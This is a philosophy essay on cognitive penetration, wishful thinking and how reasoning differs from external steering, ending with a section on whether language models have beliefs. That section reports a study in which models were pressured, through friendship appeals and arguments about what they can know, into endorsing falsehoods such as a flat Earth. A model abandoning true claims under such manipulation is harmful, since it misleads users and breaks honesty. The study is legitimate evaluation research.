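Defenders of these theories might say that dogmatism's only mistake is to let the seeming justify a belief on its own. Tucker compares this to saying that a person with a broken ankle can walk if she has a crutch. The desire would be the broken ankle, and the default right, or the good fit, would be the crutch. But these theories require the same extra ingredient for every seeming, including a perfectly accurate one. The ingredient therefore does not seem to be a remedy for the influence of desire in particular, and nobody has explained how it could be. This argument is convincing, though someone may yet find an explanation.

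A few theories pass the test. Fumerton (2013), in *Siegel on the epistemic impact of “checkered” experience*, holds that experiences justify beliefs only in combination with justified background beliefs. On the version Tucker discusses, only beliefs about seemings are constituents of justification. Willy would need justified beliefs that the pebble seems to be gold and that such seemings are reliable. The drawback is that everyone else needs the same kinds of background beliefs before they can learn anything by looking, which makes it hard to answer sceptics.

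### Desire as a basis for belief

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it was formed in a way that mostly leads to true beliefs. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman and Jack Lyons have used the example of Willy against dogmatism, and their theory does imply, as expected, that his belief is unjustified, because people who see gold out of craving are usually wrong. But Tucker thinks reliabilism has a worse problem.

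Tucker distinguishes two kinds of wishful thinking. In direct wishful thinking, someone bases a belief that P on the desire that P, treating the desire as a reason. In indirect wishful thinking, the desire influences the belief in some other way, as when Willy's desire changes how the pebble looks and he then believes that it is as it looks. Both are cognitive penetration in Tucker's wide sense. But Willy can at least point to how things seem to him, while a direct wishful thinker has only the desire. Filter Failure 2 is therefore the principle that a theory is false if it allows a belief to be justified solely on the basis of a desire. Tucker makes an exception for beliefs about one's own mind, since some philosophers think that wanting something can justify the belief that one wants it.

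The simplest version of reliabilism fails this test. On this view, a belief is justified if the person bases it on a mental state that reliably indicates its truth, meaning that the belief is true in most of the closest possible situations where she has that state. Suppose that Tucker, a bad singer who will never win a Grammy, wants not to win one and bases his belief that he won't on this desire alone. He doesn't win in any situation remotely like the actual one, so his desire is a perfectly reliable indicator and his belief counts as justified, as it would even if he based it on his love of brownies.

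Reliabilists more often look at the process that produced the belief, but they have not agreed on how broadly to describe it. If the description is broad, the process can count as reliable even when some of its inputs are desires. Tucker imagines a process that someone uses 100 times, twice with a desire as its input. Even if both of those beliefs are false, the process may be 98 per cent reliable, and the two beliefs then count as justified. A reliabilist can avoid this by requiring the process to be reliable for the type of input in question.

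Fearful Freddy is Tucker's counterexample to this stricter version. Freddy almost never lets his feelings affect his beliefs, but now and then an irrational terror of snakes leads him to believe that he will soon meet one. He has no evidence that his terror predicts anything, but unknown to him, a demon makes his fears come true. The process is reliable overall, and also when its input is a feeling, because this terror is the only feeling that ever enters it. Freddy's belief therefore counts as justified on the stricter version. His state is a fear, not a desire, but basing a belief about snakes on terror alone seems just as bad as basing it on desire, and Tucker thinks similar cases are possible for desires.

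Tucker considers three replies that Goldman suggested in 1979. A reliabilist could accept that Freddy is justified, because in his world terror is a good guide to snakes. Tucker has no objection, as long as the reliabilist stops using Willy against dogmatists. This seems fair if the case against dogmatism is only that its verdict on Willy is counterintuitive, since reliabilism's verdict on Freddy is too. But a reliabilist may have a further reason to treat the two differently, since Willy's way of forming beliefs leads him into error and Freddy's doesn't.

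Another reply is to ignore reliability that depends on someone manipulating the environment. This handles the demon case but not the Grammy case, which involves no manipulation. It also implies that victims of a deceiving demon cannot have justified beliefs about their surroundings, although most philosophers think they can. The remaining reply is that a process must be reliable in the actual world, even if the person using it lives in another possible world. But then imaginary creatures much cleverer than us could not have justified beliefs if they thought in ways that nobody in the actual world does.

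Some philosophers require instead that the process aim at truth. Tucker doubts that this excludes wishful thinking. On one account, a process aims at reliability if it exists because it was reliable enough to help a creature's ancestors survive, and evolution might have preserved a mostly reliable process that occasionally turns a desire into a belief. One of the journal's referees thought that this kind of theory still gives the most plausible verdicts. In the referee's view, a creature designed to base some beliefs on desires is functioning as it should when it does so, but Tucker replies that this would be a bad design.

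Tucker's argument better supports the claim that reliabilists have no easy victory than the claim that their problem is worse. Reliabilism's worst verdicts are about cases involving demons or beliefs that could hardly have been false, while a case like Willy's could really happen. Tucker says he will settle for the weaker conclusion that reliabilism is not clearly better off.

### Experiences as conclusions

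Siegel draws a different lesson from these cases. In *The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel (2018) argues that experiences, and the processes that produce them, can be rational or irrational. Philosophers have traditionally thought that experiences just happen to people, and that only the beliefs people go on to form can be rational or irrational. Siegel calls an experience's own rational standing its "epistemic charge". Seeing the mustard has a baseline charge, enough to give you good reason to believe the mustard is there. In *Replies to Begby, Ghijsen, and Samoilova*, she explains that a poor inference can lower the charge below this baseline. The inference may start from a belief, a fear or a desire, and the person need not be conscious of it.

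To decide whether an experience has lost its power to justify, Siegel compares it with a belief. If someone concluded that a pebble was gold because he wanted gold, his belief would be irrational. Willy's experience has the same content and comes from the same desire, so she counts it as irrational too, and it can't pass on justification it lacks. A blow to the head that made him see gold would be different, because it isn't a form of reasoning. According to *Susanna Siegel, The Rationality of Perception*, a review of her book, only something in the person's own outlook can degrade an experience.

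Lyons objects that Siegel does not say exactly how similar the origins of an experience and a bad belief must be. If only reliability can separate good origins from bad ones, her theory becomes a form of reliabilism. Another reviewer of *The Rationality of Perception* asks how the mere possibility of irrational experiences fits with what psychologists know about actual minds.

McGrath describes the steps in more detail. He thinks Willy first has a seeming that the pebble is somewhat yellowish, which leads to a seeming that it is a gold nugget. The second seeming goes far beyond the first, and Willy moves to it because of his wish. McGrath calls this "free enrichment" and likens it to jumping to conclusions. His test is to imagine replacing both seemings with beliefs. If moving from one belief to the other would be an inference by the person, the move between seemings is a "quasi-inference".

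McGrath calls a seeming "receptive" if it does not come from a quasi-inference, and thinks that only receptive seemings justify beliefs on their own. Other seemings can only pass on justification, and only if the step to them was a good one. A yellowish look is poor support for the seeming that something is gold, so Willy's belief that he sees gold is not justified. When a trained birdwatcher sees a pine warbler, the bird's general look may also lead to the seeming that it is a pine warbler, but her knowledge of what pine warblers look like makes the step a good one, so her belief is justified.

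The person has to take the steps herself. Her visual system uses cues such as the angle between her eyes to estimate how far away a tree is, but she doesn't make this calculation, so the resulting seeming is receptive. McGrath also imagines that thinking about the number 354.333 happens to change how someone's visual system works. Although the causal chain from thought to experience is inside the person, the thought gives her no reason, good or bad, for what she sees, and McGrath concludes that the experience can still justify a belief.

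McGrath's account starts from the receptive seeming, but Lyons points out that penetration might change that seeming itself. If desire makes the pebble look yellower and shinier than it is, the step from that appearance to the belief that it is gold may be good, and McGrath would have to count Willy's belief as justified. The best experimental evidence for penetration concerns basic features such as colour and lightness, so McGrath's account may not apply to the cases most likely to be real.

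Elijah Chudnoff's *Experience and Epistemic Structure* has a similar limit, although Chudnoff explains what is wrong with such experiences without appeal to their causes. On this view, an experience by itself justifies only beliefs about what it directly presents. For Jill, this could mean that she sees the shape of Jack's mouth and eyes but not his anger, which is a state of mind that nobody can see. Her experience would then support a belief about the shape, but she would need some further reason to believe that he is angry. If her belief made the shape itself look different, however, her experience would justify her in believing that he has an angry expression.

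Lu Teng's proposal covers these cases better. Teng suggests that penetration may work by mixing imagination into perception, and that people cannot get evidence about the world from what they have made up themselves, even unconsciously. If memory makes a grey banana look yellow, a person may still be justified in believing that there is a banana, but her experience gives her less support, or none, for believing that it is yellow. In a later paper, *The justificatory power of memory experience*, Teng argues that dogmatism has a similar problem with memories, which people partly construct when they recall the past.

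### The radiologist's trained eye

When a radiologist's training changes how an X-ray looks to her, her knowledge affects her experience from within, as Willy's desire affects his. Both are cases of cognitive penetration on Tucker's definition. But unlike Willy's desire, which leaves him with less information, the radiologist's training gives her more.

A radiologist and a novice may have the same sensory picture of the X-ray, while it seems only to the radiologist that there is a tumour. Dogmatists can then explain why she is justified in believing there is one and the novice isn't. They have more difficulty explaining what is wrong when fear makes it seem to a novice that there is a tumour.

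The table gives invented results for 100 X-rays, 10 of which show a tumour.

| Viewer | Seems to see a tumour in the 10 that have one | Seems to see a tumour in the 90 that don't | Share of these seemings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Radiologist | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Same radiologist, terrified of missing a tumour | 10 | 30 | 25% |

If the radiologist's training and her terror both affect her visual processing from within, they are equally clear examples of penetration. Lyons would say that the training is good because it makes her more sensitive to what is there, and the terror is bad because it makes her see tumours whether or not they are there. She finds one more tumour when she is terrified, and a hospital may accept thirty false alarms for that, but she has much weaker evidence each time she seems to see one. McGrath could explain the difference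 by the quality of the step from the shadows on the film to the tumour.

These explanations can lead to different verdicts on another of Lyons's examples. A hiker believes without good reason that there are snakes on the trail, and the belief makes her better at spotting them. For a reliabilist this is good penetration, even though it began with an unjustified belief. If Siegel's account applies, the hiker's experience of a snake loses some of its power to justify when it is a conclusion from her groundless belief, but it may lose none when the belief only makes her more alert to shapes that are really there. Tucker's definition counts the influence as penetration in both cases, provided that it operates entirely within her.

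## Telling reasoning from external steering

Tucker's definition gives the same result for both versions of the hiker's case because it depends only on where the causal chain runs. Not every chain inside a person is reasoning, and some outside influences give her reasons.

Suppose Ruth wakes up and forms a belief about whether the streets are wet. She might remember hearing rain in the night and conclude that they are. She might want them to be dry, because she left her boots at work, and so come to believe that they are dry. A neighbour might phone and tell her that they are wet. Or someone might slip her a drug that convinces her they are wet, without her thinking of rain at all.

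| | Gives Ruth a reason | Gives her no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Begins inside her | Inference: she remembers the rain and concludes that the streets are wet | Wishful thinking: she wants the streets to be dry and comes to believe that they are |
| Begins outside her | Testimony: a neighbour tells her that the streets are wet | A drug convinces her that they are wet, or a surgeon implants a desire that sways her beliefs |

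A reason, in this sense, need not be a good one. Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts Bobby, who expects to see an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so, with Jessie, who has some groundless beliefs because of a brain lesion. Bobby has a reason for his belief, though a silly one. The lesion explains Jessie's beliefs, but it is not her reason for holding them. A neighbour who lies to Ruth about the streets also gives her a reason. Lying is a way of controlling what people think, but it works through their own reasoning. External steering here covers only the bottom right-hand cell, where an outside party changes what someone thinks without giving them reasons.

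Ruth's wish belongs in the right-hand column only if it affects her without her treating it as evidence. If she thought "I want the streets to be dry, so they must be", she would be reasoning, though badly. Siegel would move more cases to the left-hand column, since she thinks even an unconscious wish can lead to an experience by a kind of inference.

Tucker's definition separates the rows, provided we say where the chain starts, but it does not separate the columns. Philosophers have offered at least four criteria for separating the columns, two from work on belief and inference and two from work on moral responsibility.

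### Holding a belief for a reason

Perhaps Ruth reasons whenever she holds her belief for a reason. Epistemologists call this relation between a belief and a reason "basing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that basing distinguishes the reasons for which a person holds a belief from good reasons that she has but doesn't use. If Ruth remembers the rain but believes that the streets are wet only because of a fortune cookie, the rain is a good reason for her belief, but her belief isn't based on it.

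On most accounts, the reason must cause or sustain the belief in the right way. "In the right way" rules out deviant causal chains, in which a state causes what it would have been a reason for, but not by serving as a reason. The best-known example is from Donald Davidson's *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His desire and belief would have been reasons for letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for those reasons, or even intentionally.

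Requiring the causal chain to be internal would not help, because everything that led the climber to loosen his hold happened inside him. Davidson also considers requiring that the want and the belief first produce a want to let go, but this raises the same question again, because that want might unnerve the climber too. Davidson despairs of spelling out the right way for wants and beliefs to cause an action.

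Beliefs can have deviant causes as well. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea on his leg, and so believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia is part of the cause, but it isn't his reason. Tucker's condition does exclude this chain, because it runs through the spilled tea. Kevin McCain excludes it by requiring a reason to be a direct cause, which roughly means that changing the reason would change the belief even if all other relevant causes were held fixed. The pain in the man's leg passes this test, unlike his belief that he sees Sylvia.

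McCain's requirement has an odd result for longer chains of reasoning. If Ruth infers from the rain that the streets are wet, and from the wet streets that she needs boots, her belief about the boots is not based on the rain. McCain replies that such a belief still depends on the earlier one.

One thought can directly cause another without being a reason for it. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes a habitual depressive whose thought that he is having fun regularly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, but he is not inferring the suffering from the fun. John Turri would require the causation to manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern. But the depressive's gloom is also a habit, so Turri would have to say which habits count.

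Keith Lehrer raised the opposite problem, a belief that seems to rest on a reason that doesn't cause it. In his example, a lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer trusts fortune-telling cards, and they convince him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and recognises that it is correct, but he so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found that the argument alone would not convince him. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the lawyer holds the belief solely because of the cards. Goldman seems right about what caused the belief, but an argument can justify a conclusion without causing anyone to accept it.

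Ru Ye's version of basing comes closest to excluding the depressive. Ye requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes the reason supports it. The depressive doesn't think that his having fun is evidence of suffering, so he fails this test. Davidson's problem could still arise with the extra belief Ye requires, since that belief might also play its causal role in a deviant way.

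### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian makes a similar idea a condition on all inference. He holds that a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. Ruth's thought about the rain is adapted from his example. He is concerned with conscious, voluntary reasoning, even if it is effortless, and not with automatic processing such as that in the visual system.

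The taking condition explains what is missing in the depressive. Boghossian thinks it also explains why no ordinary person could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The axioms imply the theorem, but nobody can see that they support it without going through a proof. McHugh and Way (2016) reply in *Against the Taking Condition* that this explains one impossibility by another, because it leaves unexplained why nobody can take the axioms to support the theorem.

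The main objection is a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose Ruth has two premises:

1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained last night, the streets are wet.

To infer that the streets are wet, she must take these premises to support that conclusion. Suppose this taking is a third belief, that if 1 and 2 are true, then the streets are wet. If this belief is also a premise, she must take all three premises to support the conclusion. That requires a fourth belief, and so on without end, so she would never reach the conclusion.

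If the third belief only operates in the background, we need to explain how a background belief differs from a premise. The natural answer is that a conclusion rests only on its premises, but this assumes the notion of resting on a premise, which the account was supposed to explain.

Boghossian considers whether following a rule could replace the extra belief. A person might follow the rule of immediately answering every email that needs an answer. If she does so by representing the rule, noticing that an email needs an answer, and concluding that she must write one, she makes an inference. If every inference involved following a rule in this way, the regress would start again. Boghossian also rejects the idea that following a rule is just being disposed to act in line with it, because then inference would be no different from one thought merely causing another. He ends up treating rule-following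 as something we cannot analyse further.

McHugh and Way list Tucker among the defenders of the taking condition, and say he understands taking as a seeming. On this view, it seems to Ruth that the rain supports her conclusion. This removes one difficulty, because a seeming arguably needs no justification. But it is still unclear how the seeming leads her to the conclusion unless it serves as another premise.

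If taking one's premises to support one's conclusion requires concepts such as support or entailment, children are a counterexample to the view that reasoning requires such taking. In Boghossian's example, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle against a tree. He thinks Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke is clearly reasoning, but he may have no concept of one claim supporting another. Boghossian quotes Philip Pettit, who thinks that a robot cannot reason if it is unable to ask whether its beliefs are consistent, a standard that might also exclude Luke.

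Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) avoid this result in *Inferential Transitions* by lowering the requirement. They think rules built into the architecture of the mind can guide a step from one thought to another, and that such a step is enough for implicit taking. In a later essay, Boghossian himself grants that quick reasoning like the rain example seems to involve no separate taking state, though an adult could certainly form one.

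McHugh and Way would replace the condition with a weaker claim. When a person infers a conclusion from a premise, she commits herself to the premise's supporting the conclusion, even if she has never thought about it. For instance, it would be irrational to conclude from a promising horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no guide to tests. This suggests checking whether a person would have to reconsider her belief on learning that the premise doesn't support it. If Ruth learns that the city covered the streets last night, she has to reconsider her belief that they are wet, because she inferred it from the rain. But if someone tells the depressive that his having fun is no evidence of suffering, he doesn't have to reconsider his belief about suffering, because he never based it on having fun.

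Even when someone takes her premises to support her conclusion, something else may cause her to do so. Suppose Ruth badly wants a sunny weekend and, after reading one vague forecast, is sure she will get one. She infers this from the forecast, but her wish makes the forecast seem like stronger evidence than it is. In Tucker's terms, the wish penetrates her taking the forecast to support her conclusion, so a single belief can come from both reasoning and wishful thinking.

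### Whether different reasons would have made a difference

Another approach is to ask what would have happened if the reasons had been different. The drug would have convinced Ruth that the streets were wet even during a drought, whereas she would not have inferred this if she had remembered a dry night.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an idea of this kind for actions. Their topic is moral responsibility, so their idea needs some adapting before it applies to beliefs. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a 1998 book, they say that, as a first approximation, a person has guidance control of an action when it comes from her own mechanism and this mechanism is responsive to reasons. A mechanism here is a way an action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or habit.

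Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the finished version of the account, which has two requirements. The first is that the cases in which you would recognise reasons form an understandable pattern. For example, if you buy a concert ticket for 50 dollars, and would have recognised a sufficient reason not to buy it at 5 million dollars but not at 6 million, something is wrong. The second is that there is at least one possible case in which the same mechanism operates and you refrain from acting because of a sufficient reason you have recognised.

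The test keeps the mechanism fixed because another mechanism might have produced the same belief if the first had not. Davidson discusses cases, made prominent by Harry Frankfurt, in which someone acts on his own choice but would have done the same thing by another route if he had chosen otherwise. Similarly, a scientist might be ready to give Ruth the drug if she fails to conclude for herself that the streets are wet. She does conclude it, so the scientist does nothing. She would have held the belief whatever the evidence, but her reasoning was still her own. To assess that reasoning, we have to ignore the drug and ask what the reasoning would have led to on different evidence.

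Todd and Tognazzini's counterexample is Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot recognise this about your pain. If his pattern of recognition counts as understandable because it has only one gap, he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have recognised the reason against it. If the gap means the pattern is not understandable, he is not responsible even when he slaps Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason not to. Both results seem wrong. One repair they consider is to require that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present.

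The same thing can happen with beliefs. A man may weigh evidence well about everyone else but believe his brother is a thief whatever he learns. His way of judging people generally responds to evidence, but this belief does not. The repair correctly counts the belief as unresponsive, since he cannot recognise the evidence that actually clears his brother.

A process can also respond to reasons without being the person's reasoning. Suppose a well-informed scientist monitors Ruth's surroundings and implants in her exactly the beliefs that the evidence supports. Her beliefs would change whenever the evidence changed, but the scientist would be doing all the reasoning. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that the mechanism is not Ruth's own. That answer requires an account of what makes a mechanism someone's own, and an origin inside the body is not enough. In a reply to critics, Fischer and Ravizza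 discuss an addict who takes a drug because he knows that resisting his urge is futile. They say that he is in an important sense passive, although both the urge and the reasoning that leads him to give in are his.

### How the state got there

A historical criterion goes back further than any of these, to how a person acquired a belief or value. In a version associated with the philosopher Alfred Mele, a belief or value that someone installed in a person is not her own if the process bypassed her capacity to control her mental life. Many philosophers argue for a condition like this using pairs of people who are mentally alike, whom Weimer calls "psychological twins" in *Beyond History*. One twin developed her outlook over many years in the ordinary way. Someone gave the other the same outlook overnight and removed whatever conflicted with it. The twins now recognise the same reasons and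 make the same inferences, so any criterion that considers only how their minds work today must treat them alike. If only the first twin's outlook still seems to be her own, the difference lies in their pasts.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, asks whether responsible people must have had a certain kind of history or need only lack a bad one. He considers imaginary adults who have just come into existence, with fully developed minds but no past actions. These examples also apply to reasoning. If such a person saw rain outside and inferred that the streets were wet, it would be odd to say that she wasn't reasoning just because she had no past. It is more plausible to require only that nobody installed her beliefs by bypassing her capacities.

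Ordinary upbringing is a problem for either version. Parents teach a child a language, a religion and whom to trust long before she can assess any of it. If "bypassing" means getting around a capacity the person already has, parents bypass nothing, because a small child has no such capacity yet. But then parents who raise a child to be unable to question them also bypass nothing. If "bypassing" means installing a state by any route that does not go through such a capacity, nearly everyone's earliest beliefs fail the test, along with much of what they later inferred from them.

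One reply is to judge an upbringing by whether it leaves the child able to examine later what she learned. That separates the two families, but the criterion is no longer purely historical, because it depends on what the child can do as an adult.

Fischer draws the line in a different place. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Derk Pereboom reports Fischer's verdicts on two of Pereboom's imaginary cases about a man named Plum. If someone manipulates Plum directly and immediately, Plum is not responsible, because he does not own the mechanism behind his action. If the interference is confined to the start of his life, he can be responsible, even though someone intentionally designed him to act as he does. On this view, an ordinary upbringing does not rule out responsibility, but an early intervention could determine a belief just as completely as a late one. To explain why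 the timing matters, Fischer needs to say what happens between the intervention and the action that makes the mechanism Plum's own.

Philosophers agree about clear cases of external steering but not about a criterion for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, nearly everyone regards brainwashing as a threat to self-government, but philosophers cannot agree on how it prevents people from governing themselves. Davidson accepts that how someone acquired his beliefs and desires may affect how free he is, but he sets this aside when he asks how reasons cause actions. Tucker's definition also leaves origins out.

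### A hypnotist's premise

All of these criteria apply to one imaginary case, in which hypnosis may be more powerful than it is in reality. Without giving her any evidence, a hypnotist makes Ruth believe that the bridge on her way to work is closed, then makes her forget the session. The next morning, she remembers that the only other route takes an extra hour, and concludes that she will be late unless she leaves an hour early. Her reasoning is faultless. Did she reach this conclusion by reasoning, or did the hypnotist steer her to it?

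| Criterion | Her belief that the bridge is closed | Her step from this belief to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Internal chain (Tucker) | The hypnotist's intention does not penetrate it | The belief penetrates the conclusion |
| Basing | She does not hold it for a reason | She holds the conclusion for a reason |
| Taking | Does not apply, because she did not infer it | Satisfied |
| Responsiveness | Fails when she acquires it, but may be satisfied later | Satisfied |
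| History | Fails | Satisfied, unless a bad origin carries over |

All five favour the step itself, at least when it is considered apart from the premise's origin. They differ mostly on the premise. On the basing criterion, Ruth's belief about the bridge resembles the beliefs that Jessie got from her lesion. But people also cannot give a reason for many of their ordinary beliefs. According to the encyclopedia entry on basing, most people cannot remember how they came to believe that tigers are native to Asia. If a belief can still rest on the reason that originally produced it, we can distinguish the belief about tigers, which presumably had such a reason, from the one about the bridge, which did not. Basing would then depend partly on a belief's history.

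The taking condition applies only to inferences, so it doesn't help with the premise. Ruth did not infer that the bridge was closed, and someone who simply sees a barrier across the road doesn't infer it either. We need one of the other criteria to tell these two beliefs apart.

Whether Ruth's thinking responds to reasons depends on which process we assess. The hypnotist would have produced the belief whether or not the bridge was open, so the way she acquired it does not respond to reasons, though the way she keeps it may. If she would drop it on hearing a traffic report, she is treating it much like any other belief. If she would dismiss the report, and even the sight of cars crossing the bridge, she has a blind spot like Tony's. In either case, her step from the belief to her conclusion is responsive, because she would have concluded something else if the other route had taken only five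 extra minutes.

On the historical criterion, the hypnotist's interference means the premise doesn't count as Ruth's own, and defenders of the criterion have to decide whether the same is true of what she infers from it. If a bad origin always carries over to the conclusion, a single implanted belief could discredit a long and careful argument, and the objection about upbringing becomes much more serious. If it never does, a hypnotist could control someone's conclusions by implanting only premises, and each conclusion would still count as that person's own. A middle course is to call the inference Ruth's reasoning and hold the hypnotist responsible for where it led her. He used her ability to reason to steer her, so she was both reasoning and being steered.

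A cleverer hypnotist could satisfy more of the criteria. Suppose he implants an apparent memory of a sign saying that the bridge is closed, and Ruth infers that it is. She now believes this for a reason, and she takes the remembered sign to support it. Only the memory has a suspicious origin. To her, the situation is much as it would be if a neighbour had lied to her about a sign. But she could have doubted the neighbour, asked him questions or noticed that he was smiling, while the hypnotist gave her no such opportunity. The historical criterion captures this difference best, because it concerns whether her capacities had any part in her accepting the memory.

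Suppose a friend then tells Ruth about the session. She now has a reason to doubt that the bridge is closed, and so to doubt her conclusion about leaving early. If she goes to look and finds a barrier across the road, she can keep both beliefs, and her belief about the bridge will be based on what she saw. A historical criterion would be too strict if it still rejected that belief just because a hypnotist first gave it to her, since she has now used the capacities that he bypassed.

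## Where the subject ends in a language model

Tucker's definition applies only if there is a cognitive state that could do the influencing and a subject that the causal chain could stay inside. The hypnotist story meets both conditions, since Ruth clearly has beliefs and the hypnotist is someone else. A language model may have no states that deserve to be called beliefs. If it has any, they might belong to a file of weights, a fraction of a second of computation, or a whole conversation.

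### Whether models have beliefs

A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will give a high probability when asked, recommend a test, and accept a bet that the result will be positive. Her belief explains all three responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether nine language models are predictable in the same way. They took 500 cases from each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify the secret werewolves), and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked 16 separate questions about each case. One asked for a numerical probability, two for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and 13 for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

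Smolin and Wilder then supposed that all of a model's answers about a case depend on one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. For the decisions, they used the equation

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

where the logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *β* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose that *α* is 2.77 and *β* is 2 for the screening question. The model is then equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 0.20. It says yes about 75 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.30, and about 16 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.10.

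For new cases, the researchers inferred *z* from the answers to the three questions about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the results. For the best models, the answer to the single question about probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers combined.

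Few people think a hospital's risk formula has beliefs, but it would pass part of this test, because one score would predict every decision that relied on it. The formula works only for kidneys, however. Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version of their equation to two of the areas and used it to predict decisions in the third. For the best models, it remained accurate. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

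A belief that predicts 16 answers might still give way as soon as someone argues against it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims they ought to be sure of: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and claim. Each conversation included up to 20 challenges. Some appealed to friendship, some argued that a system trained on data cannot know anything, and others exploited what the model had already conceded. None offered evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Spain.

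Sokol and her co-authors found that every model endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement in at least one conversation. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns. Some newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship and gave way only after arguments about what they could know, or criticism of how they were arguing. The researchers conclude that the models did not protect these claims as people are supposed to protect their core beliefs.

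This is weaker evidence against belief than it may seem. Each model had 100 chances to give way, across five conversations of 20 turns, and doing so once was enough to count against it. The researchers do not report how often models gave way, and they did not test people in the same conversations. A model might also have been playing along, although the prompts discouraged this. Even a model that was persuaded may have held the belief beforehand.

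Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They add that a user's prompt sets the goals of present systems, and that each session starts without memory of the last. One reply they consider is that every session produces a separate agent. On this view, the agent that plays chess with you today wants to beat you and has no interest in the poetry that another agent wrote for you yesterday. This reply preserves the claim that there are beliefs by limiting the believer to a single session, so it already takes a position on where the subject ends.

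Looking inside models has not settled the matter. Millière and Buckner describe probes, simple programs trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Some probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had learned from, so they had evidently picked up something other than truth. Some sceptics argue that because training rewards a model for predicting the next token, predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this a fallacy, because it confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Sceptics can also be misled by models' errors. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is more like a problem with perception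 than with reasoning.

Whether a language model has beliefs depends largely on how demanding the concept of belief is. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend on this much less. In the shallow sense, the most capable models probably do have beliefs, at least about questions like those in Smolin and Wilder's study. Such beliefs are enough to try applying Tucker's definition, which does not mention consciousness and requires a state that influences other states.

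### Four places to draw the line

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several answers to the question of which thing, if any, has the mind when a language model runs. It does not cover cognitive penetration, so the verdicts below come from applying Tucker's definition to four possible boundaries of the subject. Three of these resemble proposals in that paper, and the fourth extends the argument about the prospector's notebook to software.

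The first candidate for the subject is the weights alone. The same weights serve every conversation, so this would be a single subject talking to millions of people. Beckmann and Butlin report the philosopher David Chalmers's objections that a model in this sense is an abstract function, that it does not change during a conversation, and that its behaviour differs wildly from one context to another. Tucker's definition raises another difficulty, because weights have no effect until a computer runs them, and the resulting activations are not weights. No chain from one state to another could lie wholly within this subject, so cognitive penetration would be impossible. This would be true even if, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest might be the case, the weights store a model's standing beliefs, as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France, while its activations hold whatever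 it is thinking at the moment.

The subject might instead be a single pass, one run through the network that processes one token and produces probabilities for the next. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks passes are too weakly connected for a lasting mind to span them. According to Keeling and Street (2026), he also argues that a lasting mind is impossible because several models may help produce one character. Still, one state can influence another within a pass. In an example from Beckmann and Butlin, a model processes the words "Michael Jordan plays". At "Jordan", it combines the two names into a representation of the athlete, which activates the stored information that he plays basketball. If the representation of the athlete and the activated information both count as cognitive states, the first penetrates the second.

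Beckmann and Butlin argue for a longer-lived subject, the model as it runs on one conversation. At every token, the model stores lists of numbers called keys and values. A key indicates what kind of information is available there, and the value contains that information. When the model processes later tokens, it finds the relevant keys and uses their values. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, has 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens. Some of the links seem to carry plans. Researchers gave the model Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the second line began, then guided the line towards that ending.

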